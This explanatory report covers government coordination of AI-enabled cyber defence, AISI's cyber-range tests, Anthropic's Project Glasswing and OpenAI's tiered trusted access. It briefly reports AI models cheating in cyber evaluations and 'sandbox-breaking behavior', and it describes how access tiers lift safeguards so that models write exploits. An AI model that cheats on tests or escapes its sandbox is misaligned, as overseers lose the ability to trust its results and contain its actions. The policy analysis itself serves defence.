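# How Governments Coordinate AI-Enabled Cyber Defence and Widen Trusted Access to Powerful Models

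## Software flaws, fixes and the levels of government

AI-enabled cyber defence is the use of AI models to find weaknesses in computer systems, repair them and detect intruders. It became a pressing concern for governments in 2026, when frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it began to matter who got them first. A hospital with early access can look for its own weak points before a ransomware gang does. Several governments now try to influence who gets access first. They also use the models to check their own systems, pay for repairs, and pass reports of flaws from the people who find them to the people who can fix them.

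A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. It protects a system only once somebody installs it, and much of the trouble for governments is in getting patches installed.

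### The path of one flaw

An imaginary but ordinary case is a flaw in a free, open-source library that decodes image files. Hundreds of products contain the library, including the web portal through which a small city accepts scanned planning applications. An outsider could run commands on the city's server by uploading a specially crafted image.

First, a researcher at a university or a security firm, perhaps working with an AI model, discovers that the library miscalculates the size of certain images. The researcher then has to validate the flaw by showing that it is real and that an attacker could reach it. This means establishing which versions have it, under what settings, and whether a crafted file can really take over the program. Many suspected flaws fail at this point. If this one passes, the researcher reports it privately to the library's maintainers, or to a national agency that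 can track them down. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, everyone involved then keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready or an agreed period, often 90 days, has run out.

The maintainers write, test and release the patch. Each company that has built the library into a product must then issue its own update. The system's owner is responsible for installing it, which requires someone at the city or its contractor to find out that the portal contains the library, arrange an outage and make sure the portal still works with the new version. People often skip the final check, which involves scanning again to confirm that the fix worked, looking for forgotten copies of the old version, and searching the logs for anyone who got in before the fix.

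Government agencies have very little control over when software flaws are fixed. The software's maker decides when to release a patch, and the owner of each affected system decides when to install it. CISA, the US agency that defends civilian federal networks, can order federal departments to install a fix by a set date, but it cannot order a city to do so.

Releasing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the library and see which lines changed. If the new version checks the size of an image before copying it into memory, the old version evidently did not, and an attacker now knows what sort of file to send. Attackers can read the change directly in open-source software, while closed software requires them to compare the compiled programs, which takes more skill but is routine for specialists. Either way, the maintainers have done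 the hardest part of the search, and attackers only have to scan the internet for systems that still run the old version. Until the city installs the patch, it may be in more danger than it was before anyone found the flaw. Holding the patch back is a poor remedy, since nobody can install a fix that hasn't been released and someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime.

AI speeds up these steps very unevenly, and discovery has probably gained the most. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) told a British conference in April that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems during testing, including critical flaws that people and automated tools had missed for over two decades. He offered no independent count. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said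 government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

Validation gets faster too, because a model can write a trial exploit and run it, but large numbers of machine-found reports lengthen the queue for the people who must read them. Models can also draft patches, though a maintainer still has to check that the change breaks nothing and adds no new vulnerability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites some experts' warning that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10 percent of cases.

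Installing fixes benefits least from AI. It often has to wait for scheduled outages and available staff, and some machines are too old to take the update. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 28 percent of the British public sector's IT estate counted as "risky legacy" systems in 2024. For checking, AI tools can in principle monitor a network continuously, but CSIS finds that the strongest results for AI monitoring and repair still come from controlled or pilot settings.

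Attackers don't have to wait for an outage window or a maintainer's approval, so CSIS expects them to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can develop and deploy patches if defenders keep to workflows built around human speed. By December 2026 the NCSC was telling organisations to patch within hours rather than days. The imaginary city, whose one contractor comes in on Tuesdays, would find this nearly impossible.

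### What the British tests measured

The best public evidence of how far the models have advanced comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into unaided. The range with the longest record, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. "Zero Energy", which AISI unveiled on 1 December 2026, simulates a hardened company network.

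| Range | Model | Reported | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished runs |
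| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Before April no model had finished The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a foothold. More computing would probably have raised the scores. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research paper behind the two older ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of a plateau.

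AISI also tries to put a number on the pace. For AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its testers assigned each task in a set of shorter exercises the time a human expert would need, measuring it for over a third of the tasks and relying on experts' guesses for the rest. They then estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. If the length starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

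H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the faster rate by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI would not say whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

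These estimates are quite uncertain. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure these models, which are the most important ones to measure. The earlier trend doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving one out moves the 4.7-month figure only between 4.1 and 5.0. A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024. Lyptus used much the same method, so the agreement is weaker support than two unrelated methods would give, but every measurement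 so far puts the doubling time at months rather than years.

Zero Energy partly addresses the complaint about undefended ranges. It has endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, and its builders did not plant a route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solve as $168, over 15.4 hours. AISI spent five months building the range, and models solved it on first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

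The test left out a lot, and AISI disclosed most of the omissions itself. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI security team was responding to the attack. A Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it clashed with the simulation, and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* also describes a misconfiguration that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The result therefore concerns what a model can do from partly inside the network. The security company Irregular also found limits in an outside test in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, but it recorded no successful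 attack on a fully hardened one. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to look at how a model reached its score as well as at the score.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or slip past a competent security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his remark that the simulated network may well be more secure than many real ones.

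The delay before anyone can have the same capability matters as much for policy as the doubling time. Developers of open-weight models publish them for others to download and run, so no company can vet the users. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A head start therefore gives defenders a few months to patch flaws, if they can patch that fast.

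### Who in government does what

Local bodies run water, schools, permits and emergency dispatch with few technical staff and often with old equipment. CSIS lists the usual shortages as money, urgency and technical expertise, and adds that water and power utilities depend on industrial control systems that may need custom repairs.

National agencies have resources that no city can gather for itself: classified intelligence about who is attacking whom, staff who can respond to a serious incident, and in some cases the legal power to issue directives. Jarvis described the British government's part as setting the standard, sharing intelligence and providing support and guidance, but said bluntly that no government can take an organisation's decisions for it. He said the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than double the year before. National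 advice also has to reach local organisations. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, for example, turns the national agency's warnings into five urgent steps for organisations in Northern Ireland. In the United States, no single national agency is responsible for hardening either the whole government or the private sector, and a patchwork of rules covers 16 sectors of critical infrastructure.

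International bodies matter because many countries use the same software, such as the image library. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) exchange warnings, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports a network of such teams. Allies also lend each other responders. Some test models together, as AISI and its US counterpart did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. These arrangements can spread a warning within hours, but they can rarely compel anyone to act on it.

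### Why leave any of this to governments

Software companies and their customers already have reasons to fix flaws, and CSIS expects large technology firms to upgrade their own and their users' defences out of self-interest. Small businesses that move their data to a big cloud provider get much of that protection with the service. The argument for government action applies where these incentives are too weak.

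Shared software is the clearest gap. Every product that contains the image library gains when someone audits it, but whoever pays for the audit bears the whole cost, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Security failures also harm outsiders. If the city's portal leaks, the residents whose documents it held suffer more than the vendor who postponed the update. In finance, the damage can spread well beyond the careless firm. A joint statement by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury lists customers, market integrity and financial stability among the things that malicious use of frontier models could harm. Some operators want better security but can't afford it. A small water utility may know exactly which controller to replace but lack the money to do it. A developer choosing who gets a restricted model also has little commercial reason to seek that utility out, because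 a large software firm can protect millions of users with one patch.

Four government roles follow from this, and the cases from 2026 test all of them. Governments can grant access to powerful models or influence who receives it, which mostly affects the discovery of flaws. They can defend their own systems, where they are responsible for installing fixes on time. They can fund maintainers who lack the means to write patches and operators who lack the means to install them. They can also coordinate by collecting reports, removing duplicates, deciding which flaws are most urgent and getting each report to someone able to act on it.

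The most serious objection is to coordination, which can delay fixes. If a central body insists on checking each flaw before passing it on, the software's maker starts work later than it would have after a direct email. Jarvis, speaking for the government, said, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy." A central store of unpatched flaws could also attract thieves or tempt its owner to exploit them. CSIS notes that the US national security community has occasionally kept zero-days for its own intelligence work. Depending on one body is risky even if nobody misuses the flaws. In April 2025 the CVE programme, which gives publicly known flaws their common identifiers, came within about a day of losing its US government funding.

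The objection is strongest if every report must go through the agency before it reaches the maker, because a slow week at the agency then delays everyone. If finders still write directly to the maker and the agency receives a copy, the agency's checks don't delay the maker. Under either arrangement, someone still has to install the patch on the city's server.

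## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the agency left out

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing, a scheme to let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said it would not sell the model to the public. It chose the organisations itself, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies on identity checks.

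### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Most of the named partners make software or hardware that many others depend on.

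Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at attacking software. By the company's account, the model found its thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these before the announcement.

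Anthropic could have released the model with filters to block hacking requests, but a request to find a flaw in code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had built strong enough safeguards. It planned to refine new ones on a less dangerous model first.

Anthropic gave the partners up to $100 million in model usage credits to share. Once these ran out, the partners would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups: $2.5 million to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In return for the credits, partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within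 90 days. The announcement set no deadline for partners to fix what they found.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes more members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many vendors whose code other organisations rely on. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic would not name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

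Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. The June announcement did not specify them, but the company has since published rules for the access tier that Glasswing members now belong to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires each applicant for that tier to attest that it uses phishing-resistant login methods, replaces access keys at least every seven days, controls its staff's devices and outbound network traffic, and runs background checks. A large bank probably does most of this already, but a town water company may do none of it.

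### More than 10,000 flaws, by whose count?

On 22 May Anthropic announced that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The partners counted these themselves, in their own software. Among the few that gave details, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic published neither an outside check of the 10,000 nor the number fixed. It said details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk, which is a good reason to withhold the details but a weaker one to withhold the totals.

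Outsiders can learn more from a separate effort, Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model proposes a candidate flaw, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the project's maintainers receive a report. By 22 May the firms, with occasional help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real and 1,094 (about six in ten) deserved the rating. Anthropic used these results to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws among the 6,202 candidates found so far. The projection holds only if the remaining candidates are as likely to be real and serious as those the firms assessed first.

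| Open-source scan | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share of reports patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical, 22 May 2026 | 6,202 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All severities, 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All severities, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, recorded the May totals for all severities. The November totals come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). In May, Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun. That explanation is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches counted in November had fixed flaws reported by May, about six in ten of the May reports would still have been open more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, since some maintainers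 fix flaws without announcing it and some of the reports may have been duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding many duplicates among its reports.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic now sends most of its reports without the outside check. Of the 5,087 reports in the November total, 3,225 went directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. These may include false alarms that the maintainers have to weed out themselves.

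"Patched" in these totals means only that the maintainers have released a fix. The security company VulnCheck found several entries in Anthropic's public ledger where the patch appeared to be older than the report, perhaps because someone else had found the flaw first. In an earlier search of public vulnerability records, VulnCheck found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited to Glasswing. The search shows how hard it was for outsiders to confirm the programme's results, but it is poor evidence that the programme had achieved little, because such records often appear only after a fix.

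In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected more bluntly that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's tests did put Mythos Preview ahead in the spring, but at breaking into simulated networks, which is a different skill. Mozilla's comparison is more relevant, though it involved two different versions of Firefox and probably different amounts of effort.

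In October Anthropic published a much larger number. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organisations supplied the partner data and that developers had released over 9,300 patches, which would be about 7 percent of the flaws.

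The partners reported these flaws themselves, and "verified" does not mean that an independent body checked them. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger because so few partners took part in the survey. That may be right, but the organisations with the most to report may also have been the most likely to respond.

### CISA's two-month wait

Banks, power companies and other operators look to CISA for warnings and advice on what to fix first, but the agency was not among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. On 21 April Axios reported, citing two sources, that CISA had no access to the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems, was already using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department's Center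 for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among the officials seeking it for more civilian agencies.

It isn't clear who caused the delay, or whether Anthropic turned CISA away. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and neither organisation would comment to Axios. CISA was poorly placed to push for access, having lost more than a third of its workforce. President Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its next budget, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The episode still shows that a company could start giving defenders access to a powerful model while the main civilian cyber agency went without, and that nothing obliged the company or the White House to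 correct this quickly.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that CISA had received full access to the model about a week earlier, some nine weeks after Glasswing launched. By then Anthropic had announced a successor, Mythos 5, though a US export-control order soon halted access to it.

A US official said Cairncross's office had not yet set clear parameters for how CISA should use Mythos Preview. Technology leaders at other federal agencies had complained privately that the office had not properly briefed them on using the model to scan for vulnerabilities, according to Defense One's version of the story.

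Besides an account, an agency needs clear rules to use such a model. These must cover which networks the model may scan, whether it may scan contractors' software, and who may see the resulting list of unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Without such rules, an official may reasonably decide to scan very little. The agency also needs staff who can tell real findings from false ones, and system owners who are ready to act on them. CISA can't use its power to order fixes until it knows which fixes are needed.

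The NSA seems to have had more help. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter relayed a report that Anthropic had placed around half a dozen of its engineers inside the agency. Booz Allen, a consultancy taking part in Glasswing, said one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 collections of code, in 12 days. The company said such a review used to take months and a larger team. Booz Allen was describing its own work, and the review covered finding flaws rather than repairing them. Still, its account suggests that even a depleted agency could get a lot out of the model once it had a list of systems and permission to examine them.

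### The argument over a small group

The first argument for a small group is that it lowers the risk of leakage. Every added user is another account to steal and another employee who might misuse the model, and a company can watch 200 organisations much more closely than 200,000. But the press still reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, so a short list of members doesn't remove the risk.

Close support is another advantage. Anthropic worked with its partners on instructions for the model and on software that maps a body of code, sends copies of the model to search different parts of it and sorts the results. In May it began offering these tools to other qualifying customers for use with publicly available models, so the first group's work also helped some organisations that never got Mythos.

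A small group can also do a lot of good if it includes the right members. If Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, their users benefit without needing access to the model. This benefit is greatest for widely shared software. A hospital that runs custom software or has misconfigured a good product benefits much less, because vendors' patches won't fix those weaknesses.

Critics object to which companies get access and to who decides. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power over the security industry, where advantage once came mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reports that their shares fell along with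 those of five competitors when news of Mythos leaked in March. None of those five was listed as a launch partner, and outsiders could not tell whether any were among the members that Anthropic did not name.

The secrecy makes the choices hard to challenge. A regional hospital group can't tell whether Anthropic judged it too small or too insecure, or never considered it. The 100-million-person yardstick also favours large organisations almost by definition. It may protect the most people per account, but choosing it was a decision about public safety that a private company made in Glasswing's first months. Anthropic has conceded part of this. At the launch it suggested that an independent body might be a better long-term home for such work, and in June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

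How quickly to widen the group depends partly on whose code the new members would scan. Searching open-source projects maintained by volunteers adds to a backlog that is already too long, while organisations that search their own code can also fix it. In the three weeks after the public release of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for business customers, its users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. That is far more than the 97 open-source patches in the dashboard's May total, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own software. This is a good reason to give early access to organisations that own a lot of code and employ people to maintain it, even if they aren't well known.

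The case for a short list also weakens over time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A hospital still waiting for approval at that point would face attackers who had obtained the same tools without it.

### From Glasswing to three tiers of access

In June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocks most hacking work. Users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to the trade publication teiss. On 12 June Anthropic suspended both new models under the export-control order. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. For a time, defenders therefore needed the consent of both the company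 and the US government.

In August Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5 to people who could not use the model directly. Customers of Claude Security could have the model scan their own code, list flaws and suggest fixes, but could not tell it to write an exploit. Security companies could build it into their products in the same way. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. If the approach works, it removes much of the reason for keeping the group small, since a small hospital can use a patch without access to the model that wrote it.

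On 6 October, when the current model was Mythos 5.1, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security workers looser limits on weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers that security teams can apply for, all of which include Mythos.

Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and checking whether a flaw is real. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or a client's, with up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control, with up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant for this tier together. Glasswing's members moved into it without new approval for the models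 they already used.

The tiers produced very different results when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge under each setting. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, no attempts were blocked and the model completed 34.

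Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November at $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of the original Glasswing price. In a company test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer saying the model had roughly doubled the discovery rate in Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs.

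By 1 December, vetted US public-sector security teams could run Mythos 5.2 inside AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that teams must pass Anthropic's verification and meet further conditions. People who know the systems still have to confirm each flaw and approve each fix, and Anthropic advises IT chiefs to allocate more staff to both tasks.

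## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI lets defenders apply for its cyber models instead of starting from a list of partners. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot two months before Glasswing. In principle, anyone who does security work and passes the checks can enter the lower tier. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had trouble telling defenders' requests from attackers'. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes its answer as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

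### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was preparing a trusted-access programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's models improved from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player hacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

The pilot opened on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while organisations needed an arrangement with OpenAI. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

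On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that is less likely to refuse security work and can examine compiled programs without their source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so most of those thousands would not get the new model at once.

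Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) introduced the first participants. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) lists 16 large companies and security firms, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Cloudflare. Five of the 16 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. At least at first, an open application process did not produce a set of prominent users very different from Glasswing's.

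GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. In June OpenAI began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5, with the looser limits, into their products. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) calls this scheme the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. A hospital, for example, could now benefit through its security supplier without applying for access itself.

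Daybreak is OpenAI's name for its range of cyber products. It combines the models with Codex, a tool that lets a model write and run code, and Codex Security, which scans code, tests suspected flaws and proposes patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a loop that starts with an inventory of a customer's systems and ends with proof that a fix worked. As described, the loop covers the steps after a flaw is found that cause defenders the most trouble. OpenAI uses Trusted Access to decide who may use the more permissive parts. On 10 August it divided Trusted Access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and on 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals now take part, but doesn't give a more exact number.

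### What each tier unlocks

An OpenAI model may turn down a hacking request because a filter outside the model flags it as suspicious and blocks it, or because OpenAI trained the model to decline. Daybreak Blue removes the filters but keeps the general-purpose model with its trained refusals. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each combination of filters and model carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

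| Access, August 2026 | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue therefore gives a defender almost nothing extra for this kind of work. It is useful for more routine jobs that the filters might otherwise interrupt, such as reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating a break-in or checking that a patch works. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders.

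An example from May shows the limits at each level of access. OpenAI asked its models to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered a scanner that only checked for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When OpenAI asked for an attack on a live web address, the Trusted Access version refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and successfully tested it on a practice server.

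The wording of that last request did not prove that the person making it owned the address. At the Red level, OpenAI relies heavily on checking the customer beforehand and on the customer's legal promise to attack only systems it is allowed to test. Its rules limit Trusted Access to systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also lists activities the company's safeguards still block: stealing credentials, hiding from detection, keeping a secret foothold in a system, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

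In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but hardly more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training in exploit work, with mixed results. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it beat OpenAI's other models on every task, but OpenAI itself said it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. By November, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse. If that's right, defenders whom OpenAI keeps out of Red now get a less capable model as well as a more restrictive one.

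### Watching users and withdrawing access

After approving users, OpenAI monitors how they use the models. It limits use of the models under arrangements that prevent it from seeing or keeping the data. It is especially cautious when a customer reaches the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what system they are working on. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a user can lose some capabilities but keep their account.

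Some users say they have lost access without explanation. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person describes passing verification, receiving a welcome email for Daybreak Blue and finding the access gone a day later. Another reports the same problem. These are anecdotes, and the cause may have been a software fault, but losing access during an incident would harm a security team that depends on the model, whatever the cause.

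Monitoring also lets OpenAI see sensitive work. In late October it told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Governments have a slightly different worry, because their sessions may contain lists of their own unpatched flaws.

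### A state team applies

In April, OpenAI was working with US state governments on access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. It had shown the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington and was starting to brief the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A state's eight-person security team that wanted to use the models to check the state's licensing and tax websites might therefore have heard about the programme from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports, citing one source, that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers.

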